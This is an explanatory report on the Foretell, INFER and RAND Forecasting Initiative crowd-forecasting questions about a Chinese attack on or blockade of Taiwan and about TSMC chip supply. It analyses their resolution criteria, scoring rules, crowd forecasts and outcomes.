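# Foretell and INFER forecasting questions on Taiwan, Chinese military action and chip supply

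## The forecasting platforms and how their questions worked

Foretell was a website where members of the public estimated the probability of future events in technology and security policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, opened it in 2020. The site changed hands twice, becoming INFER in 2022 and the RAND Forecasting Initiative in 2024, though the company Cultivate Labs ran the software throughout. Several of its questions were about Taiwan, covering a Chinese landing on one of the small islands that Taiwan holds, a blockade of, or attack on, the main island, and the shutdown of a chip factory.

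China claims Taiwan as its territory and has threatened to invade if the island declares independence, as staff reminded forecasters in the background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the People's Liberation Army invade, blockade, or attack the main island* (2024). Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, including those AI developers depend on, so a war there could cut off the supply. CSET considered both subjects from Foretell's first year. In October 2020, Foretell's blog published an analysis of conflict in the South China Sea, and that December it published four scenarios for a separation of the American and Chinese chip industries.

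### From CSET to RAND

The first forecasting season began on 24 February 2020, and by October the site had about 1,000 members (Axios, *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*). CSET's idea was to collect forecasts of near-term trends and connect them to larger scenarios that policymakers cared about (Page, Aiken and Murdick, *Future Indices*, 2020).

In January 2022 Foretell moved to the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS), a University of Maryland centre that the US government funds, and became the public part of INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk). In *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*, ARLIS chief scientist Russell (2022) told forecasters that more than 2,000 people had taken part so far and that a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy would pay for the new programme. Russell also said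 that US government policymakers would now define the questions.

RAND, an American policy research organisation, partnered with Cultivate Labs in February 2024 to rebrand INFER and launched the platform under its new name that September, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024). As late as May 2025, RAND (2025) described the aim as becoming the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. Forecasters were still updating their Taiwan estimates that November. RAND closed the platform in 2026 and gave no date or reason in the notice at the top of the archive.

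The front page of that archive, which the RAND Forecasting Initiative left in read-only form, lists these totals:

| Item | Total |
|---|---|
| Forecasters | 3,433 |
| Forecasts submitted | 200,901 |
| Written rationales | 183,752 |
| Questions published | 409 |
| Questions scored | 298 |

The question archive covers the 298 scored questions and omits 111 others that the platform published. For each scored question, it gives the outcome and the daily crowd forecast, a single probability that the platform computed from its members' estimates. It does not include individual forecasts, and RAND has taken the comments offline.

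In 2022, 86 paid "Pro Forecasters" made nearly 20,000 of the season's roughly 33,000 forecasts, according to INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we're headed* (2022). INFER had picked the Pros for their track record and contributions, which probably helped accuracy, but it means that a few dozen regulars supplied much of the information behind the crowd's forecasts on many questions.

### One question from drafting to outcome

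In June 2021 Foretell asked whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, would seize any Taiwanese-occupied feature in the South China Sea between 1 August 2021 and 31 March 2022 (archived as RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army (PLA) seize control of any Taiwanese-occupied features*, 2021). An earlier version, with a deadline of 1 July, had opened in March in partnership with the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, according to an older copy from the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

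The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) describes how questions were developed under RAND. The staff took requests from researchers and the policymakers they served, settled on the broad question behind each request, and broke it into smaller ones that a forecaster could answer. For the island question, Foretell's drafters wrote several paragraphs of context. They noted that Premier Li Keqiang had dropped the word "peaceful" from a speech about reunification in May 2020, and that the PLA had held exercises that August to simulate taking the Pratas Islands. They cited the US Defense Department's view that China could invade small outposts such as Pratas or Itu Aba, and linked to commentators who thought an invasion of Taiwan itself unlikely.

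The resolution criteria then set out which answer would count as correct. They defined seizure as invasion, conquest and control by Chinese military forces for more than 24 hours, based on reputable media reports or official statements. A withdrawal after 24 hours made no difference. A raid that ended the same day would therefore have counted as a no, and so would a blockade that starved out a garrison without a landing. When Foretell reissued the question, it added that the boundaries of the South China Sea were those of the International Hydrographic Organization.

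Forecasting ran from 24 June to 1 August. Each participant entered a probability from 0 to 100% with a short written reason and could revise it later. Only the last entry on any day counted. Eighty-one people made 137 forecasts, so at least 25 of them never revised theirs. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) noted in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that forecasters on Foretell could see one another's probabilities.

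It is less clear how the platform combined 137 entries into one number. In its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, ARLIS gave a simple example in which three people's forecasts of 80%, 65% and 90% produce a consensus equal to their average, about 78%. In INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), the staff wrote that the crowd forecast would "initially" be the mean of all individual forecasts, and that they would later move to better methods, such as giving more weight to people with strong records. RAND repeated the passage two years later, still in the future tense. The archive attributes its charts to the platform's "primary aggregation method" without explaining the method.

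The island question has two different final numbers. The archive gives 2%, but in the background to its successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China seize control of any Taiwanese-occupied feature* (2022), the staff put the earlier question's final consensus at 6%. Perhaps the older figure was a plain mean and the archive uses a method that gives less weight to outliers. When most forecasts are near zero, a few high ones can raise the mean a lot. For example, if 76 forecasters answer 1% and five answer 82%, the mean is 6%, while a method that discounted the five would give a figure close to 1%.

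The window ended on 31 March 2022 with no seizure. The staff, who had sole discretion over the correct answer, resolved the question as "did not happen" on 25 May.

### How the platform scored forecasts

Resolution allowed the software to compute Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened, and lower is better. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, set out the version in Cultivate's software, which they had used for their own tournaments. It sums the squared error over every possible answer. For a yes/no question, with p as the forecast probability of yes and x equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

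Brier score = (p − x)² + ((1 − p) − (1 − x))²

If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it does not happen, the "yes" part of the score is (0.05 − 0)² = 0.0025 and the "no" part is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, for a total of 0.005. Had the event happened, the same forecast would have scored 1.805. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.5. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* works through another common version, which counts only the "yes" part and runs from 0 to 1. On that scale the 5% forecast scores 0.0025. Comparing scores across platforms therefore requires knowing which version each one uses.

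The leaderboards ranked people by a relative Brier score, which INFER for a time called "Net Brier Points". Schuler and colleagues write that the software takes a forecaster's Brier score for each day, subtracts the median score of everyone with a forecast standing that day, and averages the differences. It then multiplies the result by the share of the time the question was open during which the person had a forecast in place. A negative score means the person did better than the typical participant. Subtracting the median makes hard and easy questions comparable, since a poor raw score on a question that surprised everybody does little harm to the relative score.

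When a rare event doesn't happen, a good forecaster can gain almost nothing over the others. Someone at 0% scores only 0.0018 better than the median forecaster at 3%. In the 2022 island question, with 101 forecasters, the best relative score was −0.001665. Sempere and Lawsen put the relative scores of good forecasters at −0.05 or lower, about thirty times as large. The incentive to be precise is just as small. With this version of the score, the expected penalty for entering q when one believes p is 2(p − q)², so a person who believes 3% and enters 1% expects to lose 0.0008. The leaderboard is therefore very weak evidence of who judged the danger to Taiwan well.

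Both groups of researchers found faults in the relative score. Schuler and colleagues objected that it treats early mistakes more harshly than late ones. Of two people who make the same bad forecast, the one who made it earlier, with less information to go on, comes out worse. Sempere and Lawsen proved something more serious, that the weighting by participation can reward dishonesty. In their example a question runs for a year, and the event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks in and no chance afterwards. If it happens, the question ends at once and those two weeks are its whole life. If it does not, they make up only 2/52 of the final score. A forecaster who plans to drop to zero after the second week will then minimise

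0.1 × (1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × p²

and the minimum is at about 74%, although the honest answer is 10%. Sempere and Lawsen doubted that many people did this on purpose. Still, they quoted a member of Foretell's top 1%, who wrote under a question about antitrust suits that a yes would bring a lot of points, while a no lay years off and would probably not matter by then.

Questions about an attack before a deadline are open to the same distortion, because they can end early only if an attack happens. The 2021 island question avoided this because forecasting stopped on the day the period it asked about began, so no event could end it early.

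### Rolling questions

That early closing date was a stopgap. Foretell's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* (2021) describes a different problem with deadlines. Foretell's staff wanted to measure an ongoing level of risk, and any particular end date was arbitrary for that purpose. Their example was a question about whether Chinese forces would fire on a foreign vessel in the South China Sea by 30 September 2020. A 10% forecast made on 1 July covers three months, while a 10% forecast made on 15 September covers two weeks. If the danger stays constant, a forecast of 10% at the start of July should fall to a little under 2% by mid-September, so a decline may reflect only the shorter time remaining. Averaging forecasts from different dates therefore combines probabilities for periods of different lengths.

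Staff can solve this by asking about a future window and closing the question before the window opens, as they did with the 2021 island question, but they must then keep publishing new versions. Foretell was by then on its fourth version of the shooting question, and forecasters had to start each one without their earlier estimates to hand.

A rolling question asks about a fixed period, such as the next six months, that moves forward with the date of the forecast. In the original design, a forecast made in month 1 covered months 2 to 7. If the event didn't happen, the software scored that forecast at the end of month 7 and scored forecasts from month 2 a month later. If the event first happened in month 9, all forecasts made in months 3 to 8 resolved as "yes" at once, while those from months 1 and 2 counted as "no".

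So one running question became a series of scored questions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative kept separate pages for forecasts made in different months about an attack on the main island, such as one for 20 October to 20 November 2023 and another for 28 October to 28 November 2024. By late 2025, the period a forecast covered started on the day it was made. An entry from 25 November 2025 in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* covered the six months to 25 May 2026 and expired after one month.

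Consecutive monthly results share about five months of their six-month windows, so a year of peace yields a dozen correct "no" forecasts but fewer than a dozen independent tests.

The date of a forecast matters just as much when reading the archive. RAND's "final crowd forecast" is the last one the platform computed before a question closed. For the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Chinese security or paramilitary forces take possession of any island* (2022), which was open from 21 April 2022 to its deadline on 1 April 2023, that figure is 1%. By then China had almost no time left to act before the deadline, so the figure doesn't show what the crowd thought the previous summer. The chart shows those earlier forecasts. The 2% forecast on the 2021 island question covered the next eight months, which makes it a much stronger statement about risk, though the two figures look nearly alike in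 a list.

The archive also rounds to whole percentages. Before the platform closed, the page for the 2022 island question showed 3.73%, which would now appear as 4%. Rounding matters more for low probabilities, since "1%" can mean anything from 0.5% to just under 1.5%. Cultivate's platforms also accepted only whole percentages from forecasters, so someone who thought the chance of an invasion was one in 300 had to enter either 0% or 1%.

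## Forecasts of Chinese military action and diplomatic pressure on Taiwan

From May 2020 until the end of 2025, the platform usually had a question open on a Chinese attack on Taiwan or on the smaller islands it holds. The table lists the main ones in order of opening date. The rolling questions have more than one figure because the platform computed one for each scored period.

| Event | Period covered | Forecasters | Crowd forecast | Happened? |
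|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA invades Taiwan | To 31 May 2021 | 136 | 5% | No |
| PLA seizes an outlying island in the South China Sea | Before 1 July 2021 | 163 | 4.16% | No |
| Same | 1 August 2021 to 31 March 2022 | 81 | 2% (archive) or 6% (later question page) | No |
| China attacks Vietnam, India or Taiwan and admits it | Rolling six months, August 2021 to August 2022 | 181 | 8–10% in 2021, 3.55% at close | No |
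| China seizes an outlying island in the South China Sea | Rolling six months, January to August 2022 | 101 | 3.73% | No |
| Chinese forces take any island that Taiwan holds | Before 1 April 2023 | 149 | 1% | No |
| PLA invades, blockades or attacks the main island | Rolling six months, April 2023 to April 2024 | 173 | 0–1% | No |
| Same | Rolling six months, from July 2024 | 82 in the period to 28 November 2024 | 0% in November 2024, 1% in December 2025 | No |

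In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese People's Liberation Army invade Taiwan by May 31, 2021?* (2020), Foretell's staff defined an invasion as "initiating hostilities for the purpose of annexation". Missile strikes without a landing would have counted if they opened a campaign to annex the island, but not if they were only meant to punish it, so the staff might have had to judge Beijing's purpose from news reports. Forecasting stopped in November 2020, more than six months before the deadline. At least 97 of the 136 forecasters never revised their first estimate, so the 5% forecast combines estimates for periods ranging from six months to a year.

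The first question on the outlying islands closed on 19 June 2021, twelve days before its deadline, with the crowd at 4.16%, according to an older copy from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A constant risk of 4% every twelve days would come to about 70% a year, which hardly anyone can have believed. The figure was probably that high because people who had forecast in April did not come back to lower their numbers as the deadline approached.

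The rolling version of the island question had technical problems. An administrator voided a scored period running from 17 September 2021 to 17 April 2022, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's page for that period. Forecasters' profiles list monthly periods for the same autumn, so the software had probably divided the time again. In May 2022 the staff told forecasters that they had found several faults in the scoring of the first rolling questions. One was that the software kept scoring forecasts in the following period without letting people change them.

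The highest figures came from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China execute an acknowledged national military attack* (2021), where the crowd forecast a 10% chance in September 2021 and 8 or 9% for the next four months. The question covered three countries, and Chinese and Indian troops had fought a deadly clash on their border in June 2020, so the figures are a poor guide to Taiwan alone. An attack counted only if the Chinese government claimed responsibility and it hit another country's territory, excluding territorial waters, so sinking a Taiwanese patrol boat off the coast would not have qualified.

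The question that opened in April 2022 covered every island under Taiwan's control, including the main island and the Kinmen and Matsu groups close to the Chinese coast. It received 761 forecasts. The archive shows how they changed over time only as a line on a chart with a 0 to 100% scale, where a rise of a point or two is hard to see.

A year later INFER asked about only the main island. Twelve scored periods followed, and the crowd forecast for each rounds to 0 or 1%. RAND reopened the question in July 2024 and was due to end it on 1 January 2026. The last available figure, from about 18 December 2025, is 1% and appears on a forecaster's page from the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

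### Whether military exercises moved the crowd

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China responded with exercises far larger than those of the 1995–96 crisis, according to *Tracking the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Two of the rolling questions closed on 17 August, two weeks after the visit. The crowd's forecast on the acknowledged attack question had fallen from 9% in January to 3.55%, and its forecast on the island question was 3.73%.

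Forecasters gave an attack a lower probability just after the largest drills in decades than they had seven months earlier, but this is weak evidence about how they saw China. Over roughly the same months, the crowd's forecast fell from 15% to 2% on RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese military or other maritime security forces fire* (2021), a question about shootings in the South China Sea that excluded the Taiwan Strait. When forecasts of unrelated risks fall together, the cause may well lie in the platform. INFER's paid Pro Forecasters were at work that year, and the staff had changed how the software carried forecasts from one period to the next. The probability of an attack could also have risen briefly in early August and fallen again by the 17th.

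Later drills are no easier to test:

- In April 2023 the PLA simulated a blockade after Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor. INFER opened the rolling question within weeks, and the crowd went from 1% in May to 0% in July. There is no earlier figure on the same question to compare.
- RANE's *Taiwan Report Highlights Evolving Security Orientation* (2025) dates the next two large drills to May and October 2024. The first fell in the four months when the platform had no such question open. In the weeks after the second, 82 forecasters put the chance at 0%.
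- On 29 December 2025 the PLA began the exercises described by Walberg, in *Justice Mission–2025*. The question had three days left to run.

At most, these figures show that the crowd's forecasts were no higher a few weeks after a big drill than at other times. Some forecasters explained why. According to a profile kept by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, one who stayed at 1% through the autumn of 2025 wrote in December that, despite the PLA's exercises, there were no clear signs of an attack that would meet the question's criteria.

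### Drills, quarantines and cyberattacks under the rules

Those criteria excluded most of what China was doing to Taiwan. For the main island, the RAND Forecasting Initiative counted an attempt to land, a blockade, or an attack in which a PLA weapon hit a target on the island. A missile that flew over Taipei and fell into the sea would not have counted. A blockade had to cut Taiwan off from the world by stopping people and goods from entering or leaving, so a drill that diverted shipping for a few days would not have counted either.

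It is less clear whether a quarantine would have counted. In a quarantine, coast guard ships would stop and inspect some of the traffic to Taiwan and call it law enforcement. Lin, Hart and colleagues, in their study of what China might do from 2024 onwards, treat it as a separate option from a blockade or an invasion. RAND's question named the PLA, and China's coast guard is a separate service. Inspections might also slow trade without cutting it off. The staff would have had to decide, so a forecaster who thought a quarantine fairly likely could still have entered 1%. Cyberattacks did not count, even one that shut down the power grid.

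China's coast guard has become more important since then. The Institute for the Study of War's *The PRC Normalizes Law Enforcement East of Taiwan* (2026) noted that China had not previously kept up round-the-clock patrols around Taiwan, and that it used coast guard ships to take Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012. Global Taiwan Institute's *China's Next Target* (2026) reported that coast guard vessels entered restricted waters around Pratas six times in the early months of 2026. Foretell's question required seizure by military forces, so it might have resolved as no if the coast guard had taken Pratas in 2021 the way it took Scarborough.

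INFER's drafters dealt with part of this in April 2022 by adding "security or paramilitary forces" to the question. In drafting comments kept by the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a reviewer asked what would happen if a paramilitary group's link to Beijing was in doubt. The drafter answered that the maritime militia, fishing boats that work to enforce China's claims, would count even though the government does not recognise it, but that an attack by unknown forces would not count.

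The forecast probability depends heavily on what a question requires. An accusation from Taiwan is a much lower bar than 24 hours of control. In March 2026, forecasters on Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will Taiwan publicly accuse the People's Republic* (2026) gave a 23% chance that Taiwan would accuse China of landing military personnel on Pratas.

### Indirect measures and diplomatic recognition

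CSET had also picked events that were more common than war and might show tension building, such as Japan's air force scrambling fighters against Chinese military aircraft. On RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many times will the Japanese Air Force respond to threats* (2020), 86 forecasters gave an 81% chance to fewer than 675 such scrambles in the year to March 2021, which was the lowest of five ranges and the correct one. The question stayed open until the day after the year ended, so the final 81% involved almost no prediction.

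In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the Chinese military or other maritime security forces fire* (2020), 116 forecasters gave an 11% chance that Chinese forces would fire on a foreign vessel in the South China Sea in the first half of 2021. This did not happen. The crowd's forecast was then between 13% and 18% in every scored period until February 2022. Only shots with lethal intent counted, which excluded water cannon, rubber bullets and ramming, the methods a coast guard would use first.

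The measure closest to Taiwan was Chinese flights into its air defence identification zone, an area wider than its airspace where approaching aircraft must identify themselves. China had set three daily records in the first days of October 2021, the highest at 56 aircraft. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China send a daily record number of military planes* (2021), 101 forecasters put the chance of another record in the following month at 28%. The Taipei Times (2021) reported 27 aircraft on November's busiest day, less than half the 57 needed for a new record. Foretell ran the question for only two months.

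The crowd could have learned more from a longer run of monthly figures. October 2021 was then the busiest month on record, with 196 incursions. In February 2026 Taiwan detected a similar number of aircraft, 190, but the Taipei Times (2026) called this the lowest monthly tally since the defence ministry began publishing detailed figures in 2022. *Surge Before the Summit* (Connell, 2026) reports that by September the number entering the zone was 181 and the total around the island had risen 47% in a month. As the flights became routine, the crowd's forecasts of an attack fell from 5% to about 1%. The two trends need not conflict, since China may be flying more to wear Taiwan down without a war.

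A search of the archive turns up no question on diplomatic recognition, although Honduras switched from Taipei to Beijing in 2023 and Nauru did so in 2024. The switch by Honduras left 13 countries recognising Taiwan, according to Semafor's *Why Taiwan is losing longstanding Latin American allies to China* (2023). Such questions would have suited the platform because the outcome is public and can go either way. Honduras's new president promised to review the switch, and Ketagalan Media's *Taiwan’s Diplomatic Space and Why Honduras Matters* (2026) reported that he was still undecided two months into his term. Beijing's wider campaign was also easy to measure. The number of countries that had signed statements endorsing its "One China principle" rose from 51 in February 2023 to 119 in January 2025, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025).

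### How much the outcomes prove

The crowd always thought each of the listed attacks unlikely, and none of them happened, but the arithmetic gives little support for calling this a good record.

A forecast for six months needs converting before anyone can compare it with a forecast for a decade. If the risk stays constant, the chance of peace over several periods is the chance of peace in one, multiplied by itself. At 1% per six months, the chance of an attack is

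over one year: 1 − 0.99² ≈ 2%

over ten years: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Small differences between forecasts grow in the same way. A risk of 0.3% every six months comes to about 6% over ten years, while a risk of 3% comes to about 46%. Both look like "almost certainly not" on a six-month question, but a government or chip buyer would plan very differently for a ten-year risk of 6% than for one of 46%.

China did not invade Taiwan in any of the eleven half-years from June 2020 to November 2025. The chance of this would have been 90% (0.99¹¹) if the true risk in each half-year had been 1%, and 31% (0.9¹¹) if it had been 10%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by a factor of about three. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would now be 74% sure of the lower one. Reaching odds of twenty to one would take 32 half-years without an invasion in total, or 16 years. The record barely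 helps to distinguish a risk of 0.3% from one of 3%, because the chance of no invasion would have been 97% and 72% respectively.

Brier scores don't help compare the forecasts either, because low forecasts score almost alike after a quiet period. Even if China had attacked, a forecast of 0.3% would have scored 1.99 and one of 3% would have scored 1.88, so rating the danger ten times higher would have improved the score by only about 5%. A logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, would have separated the two more sharply, at 5.8 against 3.5, but only after an attack.

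### Other forecasts of a conflict

Because the outcomes are so uninformative, the next best check is agreement with other forecasters, provided that the event and period are comparable. Three other forecasts include numbers. *Will China invade Taiwan?*, a post on the blog Isegoria, quotes a 2021 article in which a "superforecaster", someone the company Good Judgment selected for accuracy, discussed a 14% chance of "a proper conflict" by 2026. The forecasting site Metaculus asked about a full-scale invasion, and a copy of its figures from November 2025 appears beside a question by PhilippSchoenegger (2023). Metaculus also asked about a blockade in *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan*, with figures from December 2024. The last column of the table below assumes a constant risk.

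| Forecast | Event | Horizon | Probability | Per six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island | 6 months | 1% | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2021 | "Proper conflict" | About 5 years | 14% | 1.5% |
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Full-scale invasion | To the start of 2028 | 12% | 3% |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | Full-scale blockade | To the start of 2030 | 30% | 3.5% |

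The superforecasters' estimate was close to the platform crowd's final forecast but far below its 2021 forecast of 9% per six months, which would have implied a 61% chance of an attack within five years. India and Vietnam can account for some of that gap but hardly all of it, and the crowd's early forecast was probably too high.

Metaculus users seem to have given an invasion about the same near-term rate as RAND's crowd, roughly 1% per six months, and a higher rate for 2026 and 2027. The 885 people who forecast the invasion put a 0.3% chance on its happening by 2026. That probably meant the start of 2026, about two months away, because the answer for "2025" had already resolved as no. Metaculus also defined the event more narrowly. It required at least 1,000 PLA personnel on Taiwan, according to a comment reproduced in Mantic's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion*, whereas one missile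 on a harbour would count on RAND's platform.

A six-month window can't distinguish someone who expects a war in 2029 from someone who expects none, because both can honestly enter 1%. Better scoring would not fix this. The 18% over ten years is calculated by assuming a constant risk, and the platform's forecasters never endorsed it. The 56 people on the Metaculus blockade question, who did have to look ten years ahead, arrived at 50%.

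Experts have mostly described the likelihood of an invasion in words rather than numbers. In a 2022 survey of 64 experts, 63% called an invasion within ten years possible and 10% called it likely or very likely, according to the news report *China Already Expects U.S. Forces to Defend Taiwan*. "Possible" could describe an 18% chance, but also 5% or 40%. The survey also found that 77% expected an invasion within six months if Taiwan formally declared independence. This conditional result is more useful, whereas RAND's single number combines that scenario with all the others.

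US intelligence agencies assessed in 2026 that China's leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timeline for unification, according to the summary in Takshashila Institution's *China’s Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* (2026). The 2027 date comes from Xi Jinping's order that the PLA be ready by then. CIA director William Burns said in 2023 that the order did not mean Xi had decided to invade. The assessment describes intentions and gives no probability. It is consistent with a forecast of 1% for the next six months, and also with the 12% on Metaculus, because leaders without a plan can make one and these findings do not cover a blockade or the seizure of Pratas.

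## Forecasts about TSMC and Taiwan's chip supply

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest manufacturer of chips designed by other companies and the main maker of advanced AI chips. In 2022 and 2023, INFER asked its forecasters four questions about TSMC, two on who could make chips and where, and two on interruptions to the supply. INFER's *Fireside Chat* describes the programme's purpose as giving US policymakers early warning about technology, which is harder than forecasting correctly on a question's last day.

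| Question | Forecasters | Final crowd forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC announces a European fab by the end of 2022 | 96 | 0% | No |
| Companies start volume production at 3 nanometres or smaller before 17 September 2023 | 84 | Intel 5%, Samsung 0%, TSMC 0% | Samsung and TSMC did, Intel did not |
| North America's share of TSMC's revenue falls below 40%, in each of five quarters from April 2023 | 80 | 0% for three quarters, 1% for two | No in all five |
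| An emergency shuts a TSMC fab in Taiwan for at least a day by 31 March 2024 | 107 | 0% | No |

### A European fab

RAND Forecasting Initiative staff wrote in the background to *By 31 December 2022, will the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company announce plans* (2022) that the concentration of chip factories (fabs) on Taiwan had raised concern about supply. TSMC had already announced fabs in the United States and Japan. According to a spokesperson quoted in IT Pro's *TSMC mulls Germany for first European chip plant*, the company had made a preliminary assessment of a site in Germany in 2021 but had no concrete plan.

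The question closed the day after its deadline, so the final 0% was not a prediction. The crowd forecast may have been less stable in the summer. INFER sent policymakers an alert when a forecast had changed a lot, and RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* lists one from July 2022 called "Semiconductor Fab Plans". It was probably about this question, though the title doesn't mention a company.

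TSMC announced its plant in Dresden in August 2023, less than eight months after the forecasting question's deadline. The research firm TrendForce put the investment at $11 billion, with production due to begin in 2027 and three European chip companies holding 10% each.

Policymakers would have learned little about AI chips from an earlier announcement. INFER would have counted a fab of any kind, and TSMC, which wanted to be close to its customers in the car industry, planned to start in Germany with chips of roughly the 22-nanometre generation.

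### Who could make 3-nanometre chips

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process, though the number no longer matches the size of anything on the chip. In March 2022, INFER asked which of three companies would reach volume production at 3 nanometres or below within 18 months. The question was a way to test whether anyone could keep up with TSMC.

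The archive gives a final forecast of 0% for both Samsung and TSMC, although both started volume production. Taken literally, each forecast has a Brier score of 2, the worst possible, but the zeros are probably an artefact. According to the background in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Of the following companies, which will start volume production* (2022), TSMC expected to start in the second half of 2022, and Samsung had postponed its start to that year. Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung* confirms that Samsung introduced its first process of this class in 2022. The 84 forecasters, who made 827 forecasts between them, are unlikely to have still thought in September 2023 that the two companies had almost no chance of starting.

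More likely, the staff resolved the Samsung and TSMC answers early and left Intel's open. The software would then have had no current forecasts to combine for those two, and the archive may show the missing values as zeros. The chart has gaps on days without a computed forecast, but RAND did not explain the zeros. Anyone using the archive to measure the crowd's accuracy should leave out these two answers.

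The "yes" resolution for Samsung was also poor evidence that AI developers had a second supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that low and unpredictable yields, meaning too few working chips from each wafer, largely confined Samsung's process to niche products such as chips for mining cryptocurrency. INFER had excluded trial and low-volume production, but it relied on company announcements and mainstream news to identify such production.

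### North America's share of TSMC's revenue

In *For each of the 5 quarters listed, what is the probability* (2023), RAND Forecasting Initiative staff said they were worried that the United States might lose access to Taiwanese chips. They set a threshold of 40% for North America's share of TSMC's revenue and listed that share for each of the previous 20 quarters. It had ranged from 53% to 72% and had never dropped more than nine points from one quarter to the next. It would have had to drop 29 points from its level at the end of 2022, 69%, to reach the threshold.

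To see how drastic that is, suppose TSMC's sales to the rest of the world had stayed the same. Of every $100 in revenue, $69 came from North America and $31 from elsewhere. For the share to reach 40%, North American sales would have had to fall to x, where

x / (x + 31) = 0.4, so x ≈ 20.7

This is a fall of 70%. If North American sales had held steady instead, sales elsewhere would have had to more than triple. A fall below 40% within a few quarters would therefore have suggested that something, such as a political order to stop sales, had cut off American customers in particular.

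A blockade might not have changed North America's share of TSMC's sales. If it had stopped every shipment halfway through a quarter, sales to all regions would have fallen by about half and North America's share would have stayed near 69%. The total value of TSMC's shipments would have been a better measure. The figures also come out after each quarter ends, too late to give much warning. The crowd was right all five times, but anyone could have gotten the same answers from the staff's list of past values.

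### Emergency shutdowns and the earthquake of April 2024

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any TSMC fab in Taiwan be shut down* (2023) covered shutdowns caused by any unplanned emergency, including natural disasters, cyberattacks and military attacks. News reports had to make clear that a fab had closed or stopped making chips for at least 24 hours. The shutdown had to begin before the end of 31 March 2024, Taiwan time.

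The staff gave two precedents. A computer virus shut TSMC factories for several days in 2018, and the staff wrote that TSMC suspended all production in Taiwan for two days in 2021 after 77 employees caught the coronavirus. The second precedent is doubtful, because the staff may have confused TSMC with King Yuan Electronics, a chip-testing company that stopped work for two days during an outbreak that June.

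Even so, the precedents give a rough starting estimate. Two shutdowns between January 2018 and April 2023 are a rate of about 0.38 a year. The question was open for 0.95 of a year, so the chance of at least one shutdown in that time would be

1 − e^(−0.38 × 0.95) ≈ 30%

The figure would be about 16% if only the 2018 incident were counted. Both figures are probably too high because the count starts in a year that had a shutdown, but neither is close to zero. The crowd's final 0% is consistent with them, since by then only a shutdown that began within hours could have counted. On a similar Metaculus question, *Will there be an emergency shutdown at a Taiwan Semiconductor (TSMC) facility*, 33 forecasters gave a 1% chance of one before January 2025, though that forecast may also date from late in the question's forecasting period.

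Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years struck at 7:58 am on 3 April 2024, 56 hours after the deadline. TSMC told Fortune (2024) that it moved workers out of some sites and halted operations during the quake and its immediate aftershocks. It recovered 70% of its tools within ten hours and expected the affected fabs to resume production through the night. Any fab that restarted before 7:58 the next morning would have stopped for less than 24 hours.

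Later statements leave a little more doubt. By 5 April TSMC had restored most of its equipment but not certain production lines in the worst-hit areas, according to the brokerage site Moomoo's automated summary of a company filing. Chief executive C.C. Wei later said all equipment was back before the end of the third day, TrendForce reported. The 70% is also an average, which a company with ten equal fabs would reach with seven running normally and three idle.

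Still, a production line can stop without the whole fab stopping, and none of these statements describes a whole fab idle for a full day, so the earthquake would probably not have counted even if it had struck a week earlier.

As with the questions about an attack, one year without a qualifying event is very little evidence about the risk. The strain in the rock was already there on 31 March, when the crowd's forecast was 0%, and nobody could have known that it would hold for another two days. The shaking reached 5 on Taiwan's seven-level intensity scale at three northern science parks and 4 in Taichung and Tainan, according to Chen, in *Latest Update*. A quake centred closer to the fabs might have shaken them harder and caused a shutdown that did count.

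TSMC's newest fabs recovered fastest, with more than 80% of their tools running again within ten hours. They included Fab 18, which makes 3- and 5-nanometre chips, according to TrendForce's *After Taiwan’s Strong Earthquake, Latest Recovery Progress of Major Foundries* (2024). TSMC said in its 2024 annual report that it had built better tool anchoring and seismic isolation into new fabs. That may have helped, but Fab 18 is in Tainan, where the shaking was weaker.

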